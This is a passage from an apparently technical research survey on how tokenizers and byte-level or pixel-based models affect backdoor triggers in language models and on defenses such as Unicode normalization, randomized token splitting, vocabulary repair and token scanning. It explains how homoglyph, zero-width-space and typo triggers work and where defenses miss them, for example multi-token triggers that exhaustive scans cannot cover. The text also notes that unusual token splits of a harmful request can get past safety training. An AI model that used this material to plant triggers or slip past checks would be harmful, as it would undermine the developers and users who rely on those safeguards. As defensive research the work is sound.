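ByT5 has the simplest design and reads UTF-8 text one byte at a time. CANINE reads one character at a time, then shortens the sequence with strided convolutions, which slide a window along the text and keep one output for every few characters. The table shows each model's input before any shortening.

| Version | Bytes (ByT5) | Characters (CANINE) |
|---|---|---|
| newest | 6E 65 77 65 73 74 | n e w e s t |
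| newset | 6E 65 77 73 65 74 | n e w s e t |
| Cyrillic first "e" | 6E D0 B5 77 65 73 74 | n е w e s t |
| Zero-width space after "new" | 6E 65 77 E2 80 8B 65 73 74 | n e w U+200B e s t |

A byte-level model never needs an unknown token, because every string has bytes. It has no merges, so it has no merge leftovers such as " TheNitrome". An edit also no longer changes how the letters around it are grouped. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) gives an example of such regrouping. Llama 3's tokenizer keeps " distinct" whole but splits " distill" into " dist" and "ill", so the end of the word determines its first token. The two strings share their first six bytes, and a byte-level model that reads from left to right treats them identically up to that point.

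The unusual bytes themselves remain. D0 B5 is a common pair in Russian text, but it almost never appears between an "n" and a "w" in English text. The 13 byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses may also keep their embeddings, but no typed text can produce them. Some valid bytes, such as F3, are nearly as rare. F3 appears in ordinary text almost only as the first byte of the invisible "tag" characters in a few flag emoji. An attacker can type these characters, so F3 is probably the closest byte-level equivalent of an under-trained token.

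Sequence length also remains a problem, and a worse one than in subword models, because the model has to process every byte. Hwang and colleagues compared models using equal amounts of compute on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short passage from four options. A token-based model with 760 million parameters scored 54.5%. A plain byte-level Transformer, limited to 210 million parameters by the same amount of compute, scored 40.5%.

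### Patches cut by a fixed rule

Newer designs group bytes into patches to save computation. Small layers process every byte, and a much larger network runs once per patch. The patch boundaries therefore affect how much of the model's capacity goes to an altered character.

MegaByte splits text into patches of a fixed number of bytes. With four bytes per patch and "_" for a space, "the newest ideas" becomes the_|newe|st_i|deas. The typo "newset" changes only the two middle patches. Replacing the first "e" in "newest" with a Cyrillic "е" adds a byte and shifts everything after it, which gives the_|n D0 B5 w|est_|idea|s. The DNA model with six-letter tokens had the same alignment problem. CANINE's windows also shift when an edit adds a character, but a homoglyph doesn't shift them because it replaces one character with another.

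SpaceByte starts a new patch after each "space-like" byte, which Pagnoni and colleagues define as any byte other than a Latin letter, a digit or a UTF-8 continuation byte (any byte of a character after its first). The first byte of a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space is therefore space-like. The altered "newest" splits into `n D0|B5 west` with the Cyrillic letter and `new E2|80 8B est` with the zero-width space. This rule always puts a boundary after the first byte of a foreign character inside an English word, but a typo made of ordinary letters creates no boundary.

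### Patches cut where the next byte is hard to predict

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues developed at Meta, places boundaries according to uncertainty. A separate byte-level language model with 100 million parameters reads the text first. For each position *i*, it calculates the entropy of its prediction from the preceding bytes:

$$H(x_i)=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

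The sum runs over all byte values *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next byte and grows as more values become plausible. One rule starts a new patch wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold, and another wherever it rises by more than a threshold from one byte to the next. For example, the first rule splits "George R.R. Martin" into "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin". The second patch runs to the end of the name because the rest is easy to predict after "Ge".

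The entropy at a position depends only on earlier bytes, so a surprising byte cannot create a boundary before itself. It can create one directly after itself if it makes the small model's prediction of the next byte uncertain. In "newset", the decision whether to place a boundary before the "s" is the same as for the "e" in "newest", since both follow "new", so the boundaries can differ only from the next letter on.

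With a Cyrillic "е", the uncertainty comes after D0, which shows that a Cyrillic letter has begun but not which one. Suppose the small model gives six letters equal probability after the "n" and ten letters equal probability after D0. The entropy, in natural logarithms, then rises from 1.8 to 2.3. Pagnoni and colleagues applied the second rule in an 8-billion-parameter model, with a threshold of 0.6 in training and 0.1 in testing. If those thresholds are also in natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 would split the letter in testing but not in training. With a zero-width space, 80 is easy to predict after E2 because dashes and curly quotation marks also begin with E2 80. The third byte, 8B, is harder to predict, so a boundary could fall before it. These are inferences from the rules, as Pagnoni and colleagues tested neither look-alike letters nor invisible characters.

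BLT also has a partial substitute for a vocabulary. It adds learned vectors to each byte's embedding, one for each sequence of three to eight bytes that ends at that byte. A hash function picks these vectors from tables with 500,000 rows by turning each sequence into a row number. Replacing one byte in the middle of a text changes 33 of these sequences (three of length three, four of length four, and so on up to eight of length eight), and therefore 33 lookups spread over eight positions.

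This could help a model recognize a trigger, since each of those lookups can carry part of the signal. However, clean text will nearly always have already trained the rows that a trigger's sequences use. There are about 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences alone, so many sequences share each row.

### Boundaries that the model learns

H-Net, the model that Hwang and colleagues introduced, learns its boundaries together with everything else. An encoder of a few small layers turns each byte into a vector $\hat{x}_t$ that also reflects the earlier bytes. Two learned matrices, *W*<sub>q</sub> and *W*<sub>k</sub>, then produce $q_t=W_q\hat{x}_t$ and $k_t=W_k\hat{x}_t$, and a boundary score compares each position with the one before it:

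$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{q_t^{\top}k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Position *t* becomes a boundary if *p*<sub>t</sub> is at least 0.5, which means the similarity is zero or negative. Only the vectors at boundaries go to the main network. The others skip it and go to a decoder, which combines them with the main network's output to predict the next byte.

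Here the current byte does affect its own score. If the encoder's vector for D0 differs enough from its vector for the preceding "n", the foreign byte becomes a boundary and the main network takes a step on it. The trigger would then have its own vector in the part of the model that holds most of the parameters. However, the model learns what counts as similar, so an unexpected byte may not count as dissimilar. Hwang and colleagues did not test look-alike or invisible characters, so this argument is also untested.

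The simplest H-Net places most boundaries at spaces, and the vector at a space has to summarize the word before it. A typo then changes that summary without adding a step. H-Net often finds the boundary between two words even when the space is missing. During training, a penalty keeps the average patch near a target length, but nothing limits the number of boundaries in a particular text. A passage full of odd characters could therefore receive many more steps than usual.

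Two successors from 2026 change how H-Net learns its boundaries. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, measure how well a model's boundaries match the difficult parts of a text. Their measure divides the average surprise of the next byte at patch starts by the average over all positions, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the byte. They also add a loss that raises the boundary score where the next byte is hard to predict:

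$$\big(1-P_{t+1}-p_t\big)^2$$

Here *P*<sub>t+1</sub> is the probability the model gave the actual next byte. The model must set the score before seeing that byte, so the best it can do is match the average of 1 − *P*<sub>t+1</sub> over the possible next bytes. If its probabilities are accurate, that average is 1 − Σ*P*(*v*)², which is 0.9 for ten equally likely bytes and about 0.02 when one byte has a probability of 99%. Like BLT's rule, this loss favors a boundary right after a byte that makes the next byte hard to predict, and D0 in an English word is probably such a byte.

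In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) gradually raise the target patch length from 5 to 6.5 bytes during training. In their example, an ordinary H-Net splits "checking" after "ch", while their version keeps the word whole. Two models of the same design can therefore split the same word differently, so an attacker would find the boundaries harder to predict than a published tokenizer's output.

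### Robustness to noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on HellaSwag with five kinds of noise: deleting 10% of the characters, repeating 20% of them up to four times, randomizing upper and lower case, capitalizing everything, and capitalizing everything with a space between letters. Hwang and colleagues used the same kinds of noise for H-Net. Each group also trained a token-based model of the same size on the same data. None of the models in the table had extra training on noisy text.

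| HellaSwag accuracy | Token-based, 8B | BLT, 8B | Token-based, 1.3B | H-Net, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 79.1% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Deletion | 53.8% | 58.2% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| Repetition | 57.0% | 66.6% | 28.5% | 31.2% |
| Random case | 55.3% | 65.7% | 28.0% | 39.2% |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 30.9% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 43.0% | 58.4% |

Averaged over the five kinds of noise, BLT leads its token-based counterpart by about 8 points and H-Net leads by about 6. Among the kinds of noise that alter letters, BLT's lead is smallest (4.4 points) for deletion, which is the closest to a typo. H-Net's lead for deletion is only 2 points. Most of H-Net's advantage comes from capital letters, and it does slightly worse than the token-based model with spaced capitals.

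Guessing at random gives 25% on this test, so Hwang and colleagues also calculate how much of a model's accuracy above chance survives the noise:

$$\text{robustness score}=100\cdot\frac{\text{noisy accuracy}-0.25}{\text{clean accuracy}-0.25}$$

By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net keeps 39.5% of its ability and the token-based model keeps 22.2%. For deletion alone, the same formula gives 22% and 17%. The score can make a weak model look robust. The plain byte-level Transformer with 210 million parameters scores 36.9, against 20.2 for the token-based model with the same computing budget, but their average accuracy on noisy text is almost identical, at 30.7% and 30.9%. The byte-level model scores higher because it is less accurate on clean text.

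More training data can largely make up for the tokenizer. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16 times as many tokens as the 8-billion-parameter models in the table, averaged 64.3% on the noisy texts, close to the 65.1% average of BLT's five scores.

Dang and colleagues later found a smaller benefit when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net and a 1.5-billion-parameter token-based model on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. With random case, H-Net scored 26.9% and the token-based model 25.7%, a lead of about one point, compared with the 11 points that Hwang and colleagues measured. The scores were 28.2% and 26.6% with deletion, 29.0% and 26.9% with repetition, and 31.2% and 29.7% with spaced capitals. Their version with a rising patch length gained a further 0.1 to 1.4 points. All these results are so close to chance that they are weak evidence of how well either model understands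 misspelled text.

Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, tested five byte-level models, each with about 100 million parameters, on the same perturbations. The models scored between 26% and 30% on the noisy texts, but they scored at most 30.3% even on clean texts, so the test could hardly show any loss.

### Reading text as images

A homoglyph looks normal to a person, so a model that processes words as images might not be affected by it either. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) replaced the embedding table of a small Llama-style model with images of the vocabulary entries. The software draws each entry at 20 by 50 pixels, enlarging short words and shrinking long ones to fit, and a learned linear layer turns the image into the vector that the rest of the model receives.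 The model still chooses its output from 32,001 ordinary tokens.

Researchers replaced a growing share of the characters in English passages with substitutes from a list and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Characters replaced | Token-based model | Pixel-based model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 269 | 139 |
| 10% | 18,581 | 185 |
| 30% | 63,840 | 311 |
| 50% | 79,457 | 485 |

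The gap is huge, but the experiment gave the pixel-based model an advantage it would not have in practice. Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered text splits into tokens at the same places as the clean text. A real tokenizer might split "newest" with a Cyrillic "е" into five pieces. The software would draw each piece separately and enlarge it to fill its frame, so the result would look nothing like the picture of "newest". They acknowledge this and leave it as an open problem. Both models were also small, trained for about five hours on one graphics processor.

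If software split the text at spaces and rendered each whole word as an image, a Cyrillic "е" would not work as a trigger in any font that draws it exactly like the Latin letter. Neither would a zero-width space, unless the font marks it with a box. This is the only design described here whose input layer could give the altered word and the clean one the same representation. A typo would still be visible, and so would any look-alike that differs by a few pixels. In one altered sentence, the pixel vectors were very similar to the clean ones but not identical (Yang and colleagues give the cosine similarity as 0.86 in one place and 0.89 in another). A model trained on poisoned examples could learn to respond to even a small difference.

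### Resistance to noise and resistance to a trigger

These tests measure whether an untampered model still answers correctly when the text contains errors. A backdoor, however, depends on the model being able to tell altered text from clean text. The same model can understand a misspelled "newest" as the intended word and also detect that the fourth letter is wrong.

Byte-level models are good at registering character-level details. Pagnoni and colleagues used CUTE, a set of tasks about the spelling and composition of words, to compare BLT with a token-based model of the same size trained on the same data. BLT spelled words correctly in 99.9% of cases and the token-based model in 1.1%. When asked to replace one letter in a word, BLT succeeded in 48.7% of cases and the token-based model in 0.4%. Llama 3.1 succeeded in 1.2% despite its much larger training set. Khadangi's model goes further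 by carrying the eight bits of every byte through all its layers of compression without loss, so that the exact characters remain available at the end.

Training on a poisoned dataset rewards this ability, and a byte-level model always receives different input for clean and triggered texts. The signal may also be more uniform than in a subword model. Swapping two letters produces different subword fragments in different words, whereas a Cyrillic "е" inside any English word gives a byte-level model the same two bytes with Latin letters on either side. That pattern could be easy to learn from a few dozen varied examples.

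Other considerations favor the defender. A byte-level model has few rare embeddings for the attacker to use, so it has to learn the trigger as a combination of bytes in its later layers. It also has to recognize that combination across more positions. The closest evidence is the DNA comparison, where the single-letter model learned one more trigger than the other model, but the two differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to tokenization.

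A single search of preprints from 2025 onward found no backdoor experiment on a byte-level text model, though one may well exist. A useful experiment would train a byte-level and a token-based model of equal size on the same poisoned text and compare how many poisoned documents each needs to learn a typo, a homoglyph or a zero-width space as a trigger. Until someone reports such a comparison, the HellaSwag results should not count as evidence that byte-level models are more or less resistant to backdoors.

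Byte-level input would also remove one way to find a trigger. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) reports that when a defender trains only the embedding layer on poisoned data, the embeddings of trigger tokens diverge clearly from those of clean tokens, and that the backdoor's success depends heavily on the trigger tokens' own parameters. The defense uses these findings to identify suspicious tokens and remove the backdoor during training, and it worked against four attacks on pretrained language models. A byte-level model has no embedding row that belongs only to the trigger. The byte D0 also begins dozens of other Cyrillic letters, so resetting its embedding would damage the model's Russian.

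### Byte-level models built from token-based ones

Training a byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so some developers convert an existing model. Pagnoni and colleagues started BLT's large network from the weights of Llama 3.1. After further training on 220 billion tokens, the converted model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 25.2% for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of text. Hwang and colleagues placed the main layers of Llama 3.2 inside an H-Net, froze them, and trained only the layers around them. This model scored 51.9% on MMLU, compared with 56.1% for the original.

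In that conversion, an extra loss trains the new layers to start a patch wherever Llama's tokenizer would start a token. Another pushes each patch's vector toward the embedding of the matching token. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) uses a similar method and aligns the boundaries with the ends of tokens. A converted model cannot copy the tokenizer perfectly, because it must choose each boundary before it reads the rest of the word, and the tokenizer's choice between " dist" and " distinct" depends on the rest. But the more closely the model copies the tokenizer, the more of the tokenizer's response to a typo it is likely to inherit.

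A converted model could also inherit a backdoor. The fingerprint-removal experiments suggest that a trigger's effect lies partly in the layers that process every input, and conversion reuses those layers. The trigger would have to reach them through new input layers, which learn to reproduce the original embeddings only for text in the conversion data. A rare trigger would probably not appear in that data, so the backdoor might stay in the weights without any input that reliably activates it. A backdoor whose trigger is made of common tokens would be more likely to survive, because the new layers would have learned each token's embedding.

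## Changing the tokenizer's input or vocabulary as a defense

A developer who keeps a subword model can still change the text before the tokenizer reads it, how the tokenizer splits it, or which tokens are in the vocabulary. A defender can also leave the tokenizer unchanged and test every token in the finished model for suspicious effects. Researchers developed most of these methods for other problems, such as misspelled text or attempts to fool detectors of AI-written text, so much of the evidence about backdoors is indirect.

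### Normalizing characters and deleting invisible ones

Unicode often allows more than one way to write the same text. The letter "Å" can be one character (U+00C5) or an "A" followed by a combining ring (U+0041 U+030A). Normalization converts such variants to a single form. The Unicode Consortium defines four normalization forms, and NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC unifies only exact equivalents, such as the two versions of "Å". NFKC also replaces characters that differ from an ordinary one mainly in style. UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)* gives the examples of a full-width "ａ" becoming "a", "①" becoming "1" and "x²" becoming "x2".

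NFKC also turns the long s into an ordinary "s", as a conversion table in *Stringalign* (2026) illustrates. Gemma's under-trained token " müſſen" would therefore never reach the model, because the tokenizer would receive the common word "müssen". But NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "е" alone, because it is a separate letter and not a style of the Latin one. A defender needs a different step for each kind of edit:

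| Edit to "newest" | Character | Step that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width "e" | U+FF45 | NFKC |
| Cyrillic "е" | U+0435 | A table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Deleting Unicode's format characters (category Cf) |
| Variation selector | U+FE0F | None of these; it needs its own rule |
| Typo "newset" | none | None |

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested the first three steps on documents they had altered to confuse detectors of AI-written text. Of the documents containing zero-width characters, cleaning restored 97% byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed unusual characters in the original text.

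Homoglyphs were harder to reverse. A hand-picked table of 47 pairs replaced 61.8% of the look-alikes and restored 31% of the documents exactly. Unicode's full list of confusable characters replaced 98.0%, but unlike the small table, it made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more unaltered human text. The full list is meant for detecting suspicious strings and treats even the digit "1" and the letter "l" as confusable, so using it to rewrite text damages ordinary words and numbers. The pairs missing from a short table matter more against a backdoor than against the attacks in this test, because a backdoor attacker needs only one look-alike that the table lacks.

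Deleting invisible characters harms some users. Persian writers put a zero-width non-joiner inside many words to keep neighboring letters from connecting. The emoji for a woman working at a computer is a woman and a laptop linked by a zero-width joiner, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate emoji. A filter that deletes all format characters would remove both of these, along with the tag characters in the Scottish flag emoji. A narrower rule could delete them only between Latin letters, but a trigger hidden in Persian text or an emoji would then survive. NFKC normalization can also change meaning, since it turns "10²" into "102".

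The defender must also decide where to apply these steps. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-written text with and without normalization, then tested each version on both normalized and unnormalized text. The third column of the table shows the share of AI-written text the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human text. The last column is an inference about backdoors, which they did not study.

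| Training text | Text at use | AI text caught | Likely fate of a homoglyph trigger that the step covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | Not learned, and cannot reach the model |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | Not learned |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | Learned and active |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | Learned, but blocked at the input |

Normalizing only the input worked best. The raw training data contained altered copies of many documents, from which the detector learned to handle such alterations. Normalization made 35.4% of the rows in a sample identical to other rows, and deduplication then removed them. Normalizing only the training text gave the worst result, because the detector then had to process characters in use that were absent from its training data.

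A model trained on raw text can learn the attacker's rule, which stays in its weights and becomes active again if anyone runs the model without the cleaning step. Applying the same cleaning step during training and use avoids this and also keeps unfamiliar characters out of the input. The poisoned examples are then just a few texts with wrong labels. Some are easy to spot, because if the clean original of a poisoned comment is also in the dataset, the defender will find two identical texts with opposite labels.

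The `<SUDO>` trigger, rare strings such as "cf" and ordinary typos pass through all these steps unchanged, because they contain only standard characters.

### Varying how words are split

A typo trigger produces the same fragments every time because the tokenizer always splits a word the same way. Kudo, who introduced the unigram tokenizer, proposed subword regularization, which samples a split according to its probability during training instead of always using the best one. BPE-dropout does something similar for BPE by skipping merges at random (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*).

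With the merges from the four-word corpus, "newset" normally becomes new|s|e|t. Building "new" takes two merges, n+e and then ne+w. If the tokenizer skips each with a probability of 10%, three splits are possible:

- new|s|e|t, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- ne|w|s|e|t, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%
- n|e|w|s|e|t, with probability 10%

The tokenizer sometimes splits the correctly spelled "newest" into fragments too, and these appear with normal answers, so fragments become a weaker sign that something is unusual. The poisoned examples also spread over several token sequences, so the model trains on each sequence less often.

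However, the attacker's output follows all of these sequences, so the model may learn every variant. That would be easy in this example, since all three end in s|e|t. BPE-dropout does even less against a homoglyph that the tokenizer already encodes as single bytes, such as D0 and B5, because skipping merges cannot split a single byte.

Training on varied splits makes models respond similarly to different splits of the same text. Steger and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned in the usual way on puzzles about the letters in words, lost 29.8% of its accuracy when they split the test questions randomly. After fine-tuning with enough random splits, the model's accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test text, and its accuracy on normal splits did not fall. If the training data contains poisoned examples, this method should also make the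 trigger more robust to different splits.

An attacker may even want a backdoor that responds to many words. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) attacked translation systems using a single subword as the trigger. The tokenizer split "Brunson" and "Watson" into two pieces each, and both words shared the piece "son". By poisoning that piece, they could also turn invented names such as "cyson" and "sison" into triggers.

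A defender could instead leave training unchanged and vary only how users' prompts are split into tokens. This defense requires models to understand nonstandard splits, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that they tolerate them surprisingly well. The table gives the average share of normal performance that three instruction-tuned models kept across 20 tests.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
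|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models began to tolerate odd splits when developers trained them to follow instructions. Models with only pretraining also seemed to understand the text, but they treated the splits as misspellings and continued in the same style, writing words such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their result does not settle whether a new split would disable one. A trigger that depends on exact tokens might fail, but a model that can reassemble an ordinary word from unfamiliar pieces may also reassemble a trigger word.

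The performance loss depends on the user's language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, more than twice as much as Qwen3 8B (11.4%) or Gemma 3 12B (9.9%). The losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Fine-tuning on varied splits reduced the losses, and doing so with English text alone also helped in other languages. Some unusual splits of a harmful request can also get past a model's safety training, as earlier work cited in the paper showed in English.

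One method, *MBTSAD*, has been tested directly against planted triggers. Ding, Niu and Yi (2025) assumed that a defender has downloaded a backdoored BERT classifier and has a clean 20% of the original training data. They made three altered copies of each clean text by splitting some tokens in two at random points, so that "stirring" became "st irring", and retrained the model on these copies. They then trained the original backdoored model to imitate the retrained one, including its attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the others. The table shows attack success on short film reviews for three ways of planting the backdoor.

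| Backdoor | No defense | Training on ordinary clean text | Training on split text | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.88% | 65.02% | 33.38% | 9.65% |
| Layer weight poisoning | 94.41% | 93.43% | 25.98% | 15.90% |
| Embedding poisoning | 95.17% | 93.78% | 38.38% | 12.83% |

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most 2.1 points. Split text worked much better than the same clean data unsplit, which is good evidence that varied splitting can weaken a backdoor after the attack. The defender's texts contained no poisoned examples, so the model could not learn new variants of the trigger from them. If splitting is varied during the poisoned training itself, the model can learn those variants. Ding and colleagues also inserted visible breaks into words, which changes more than BPE-dropout does, and tested only whole-word triggers, so their figures may not apply to typos or homoglyphs.

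### Removing and replacing bad tokens

Changing the vocabulary is a more targeted remedy for triggers made of under-trained tokens. *LiteToken*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), removes merge leftovers from an existing tokenizer without retraining the model. To find them, it counts how often each token appears in a large text sample and calculates

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

where *F*<sub>1</sub> is the number of times the token appears on its own in the final output and *F*<sub>2</sub> is the number of times it appears inside longer tokens built from it. If " includ" stands alone 20 times and forms part of " include" or " including" 980 times, *R* is 0.02. A useful prefix such as "re" can have a low ratio as well, so LiteToken also checks how varied a token's neighbors are. It removes only tokens that have a low ratio and whose neighbors on at least one side are mostly the same few tokens.

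When the normal tokenizer outputs a removed token, LiteToken undoes the merges that formed it, then joins the pieces again without using any removed token. For example, " democr|atically" becomes " democratic|ally". Sun and colleagues removed 4.1% to 10.4% of the English part of six vocabularies, including 7,966 tokens from Llama 3's.

A test of LiteToken used 10,000 questions with spelling errors that exposed leftover tokens, such as when "asssembly" becomes ass|sembly. The errors lowered the score of Qwen3 8B by 1.78% with the original tokenizer and 0.82% with LiteToken. Side effects on clean text were small. Qwen3 8B's score on a standard reading test fell from 0.833 to 0.829, and the average sentence took slightly more tokens. LiteToken changes only tokens made of ASCII characters, so leftover tokens in other scripts remain.

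LiteToken should remove a trigger that relies on a leftover such as " taxp" if its filters catch the token. However, it would not remove complete rare strings. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not part of any longer token, so *F*<sub>2</sub> is zero and *R* is 1 no matter how rarely the string appears.

*GlitchPatch*, by Tang and colleagues, covers both kinds of token because it selects tokens by whether the model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of a string. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merges that produce these tokens. This repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, so the total number of failing tokens rose. Normal tokens broke because the tokenizer forms some glitch tokens as intermediate steps in building normal words. Without the leftover "rastructure", for example, it can no longer build "Infrastructure".

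GlitchPatch therefore lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the numbers of the bad tokens. For each one, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes and scores them with 12 test prompts:

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_{+}}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

*N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of failed prompts that the replacement repairs, *N*<sub>reg</sub> the number of successful prompts that it breaks, *m*<sub>+</sub> the number that succeeded originally, and Δ the number of added tokens. Suppose 3 of the 12 prompts for a token originally succeed. A replacement that repairs 8 of the 9 failed prompts, breaks 1 successful prompt and adds two tokens scores 0.667 − 0.667 − 0.005, just below zero. One that repairs 7, breaks none and adds one token scores 0.58. GlitchPatch accepts only replacements that score above 0.05, and it requires further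 tests on separate prompts before it adds a rule.

Across ten models, the method repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token stopped working, because the rules never change them. The average delay for users was below 0.1%. Some tokens, such as single bytes, have no replacement, and these made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 27B. The rules apply to only one version of one model, so a developer must rebuild the table after any fine-tuning. Rebuilding took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight graphics processors.

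Neither group's main experiments include a planted trigger. In principle, GlitchPatch would replace an under-trained trigger token that fails its tests, and a backdoor tied to that token's embedding would no longer activate. But the replacement spells the same string, so a model that learned the trigger by its spelling might still respond. Neither method changes new|s|e|t, because every token in it works normally.

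### Scanning every token for hidden effects

A trigger token can pass every spelling and repetition test and still activate a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) instead searches for the hidden effect. Liu and Zhang tested LoRA adapters for image generators, which users download in large numbers from public sites. The method compares each adapter with the original model and needs no example of the trigger.

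The method relies on what repeated training does to the adapter's weights. Each prompt that contains the trigger changes a weight matrix in the direction of the trigger's vector, and these changes add up. If Δ*W* is the total change to the matrix and *h*(*w*) is the vector of a token *w*, then approximately

$$\Delta W\,h(w)\approx-\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)\,\bar h_t^{\top}h(w)$$

Here η is the learning rate, *n* the number of training prompts that contain the trigger, δ<sub>i</sub> the error signal from prompt *i*, and $\bar h_t$ the typical vector of the trigger. The final product is large for the trigger and for any token with a similar vector.

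TokenScanner inserts every token of the vocabulary into four short phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter changes the model's internal response. For adapters that change the image-generating network, it divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. The result ranges from 0.25, when all 20 are equal, to nearly 1, when a few tokens stand out. For adapters that change the text encoder, it uses the largest change in any token's vector. TokenScanner flags an adapter as suspicious if it scores higher than 90% of a set of harmless ones.

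Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored and 840 harmless adapters. The scan detected 96.55% of the backdoored ones, and a token of the true trigger was among the top five candidates in 99.40% of cases. It also detected every backdoor in a version of the homoglyph attack by Struppek and colleagues. Each scan takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, not counting the time to load the model. However, the scan also flagged 10.95% of the harmless adapters. If one adapter in 100 were backdoored, only about 8% of the flagged adapters would be.

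Most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar vectors, also activated the backdoor. If the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" may score highly too. This makes a backdoor easier to find, because the defender needs to find only one of these tokens, but it can also hide the pattern that the scan looks for. With the trigger "pass=9071", more than 900 tokens had raised scores, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Liu and Zhang could detect the backdoor again when they compared the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000.

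A backdoor that responds only to a complete sequence of tokens is much harder to find this way. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a scan of single tokens is quick, but each added token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 128,256. The table assumes a million tests per second.

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,256 | 0.13 seconds |
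| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 hours |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 67 years |
| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 million years |

"Newset" has four tokens, too many for an exhaustive search to find. Single tokens may produce part of the trigger's effect, as "James" and "Bond" did in the classifiers of Sivapiromrat and colleagues. But in the LoRA experiments on language models, backdoors without a rare token responded only to close variants of the trigger, so their individual tokens might give no signal. Searches of the training data, such as *BFClass*, don't have to guess the sequence, but single-word statistics can miss it too. *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, which looks for abnormal embeddings during training, leaves open whether its findings hold for larger language models.

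Checking prompts as they arrive avoids the search, because an attacker has to include the trigger in a prompt to use the backdoor. Liu and Zhang adapted their scores to this task by measuring each token in its actual prompt, where its vector also reflects the words around it. Over 15 attacks on image generators, the check caught an average of 95.91% of triggered prompts, flagged 3.65% of harmless ones, and took about a millisecond per prompt. It was weakest against two attacks on adapters whose ordinary activation word also produces a strong response, catching 69.0% and 75.6% of triggered prompts. The check also needs a clean base model for comparison, and a developer who trained a language model from scratch on poisoned data does not have one.
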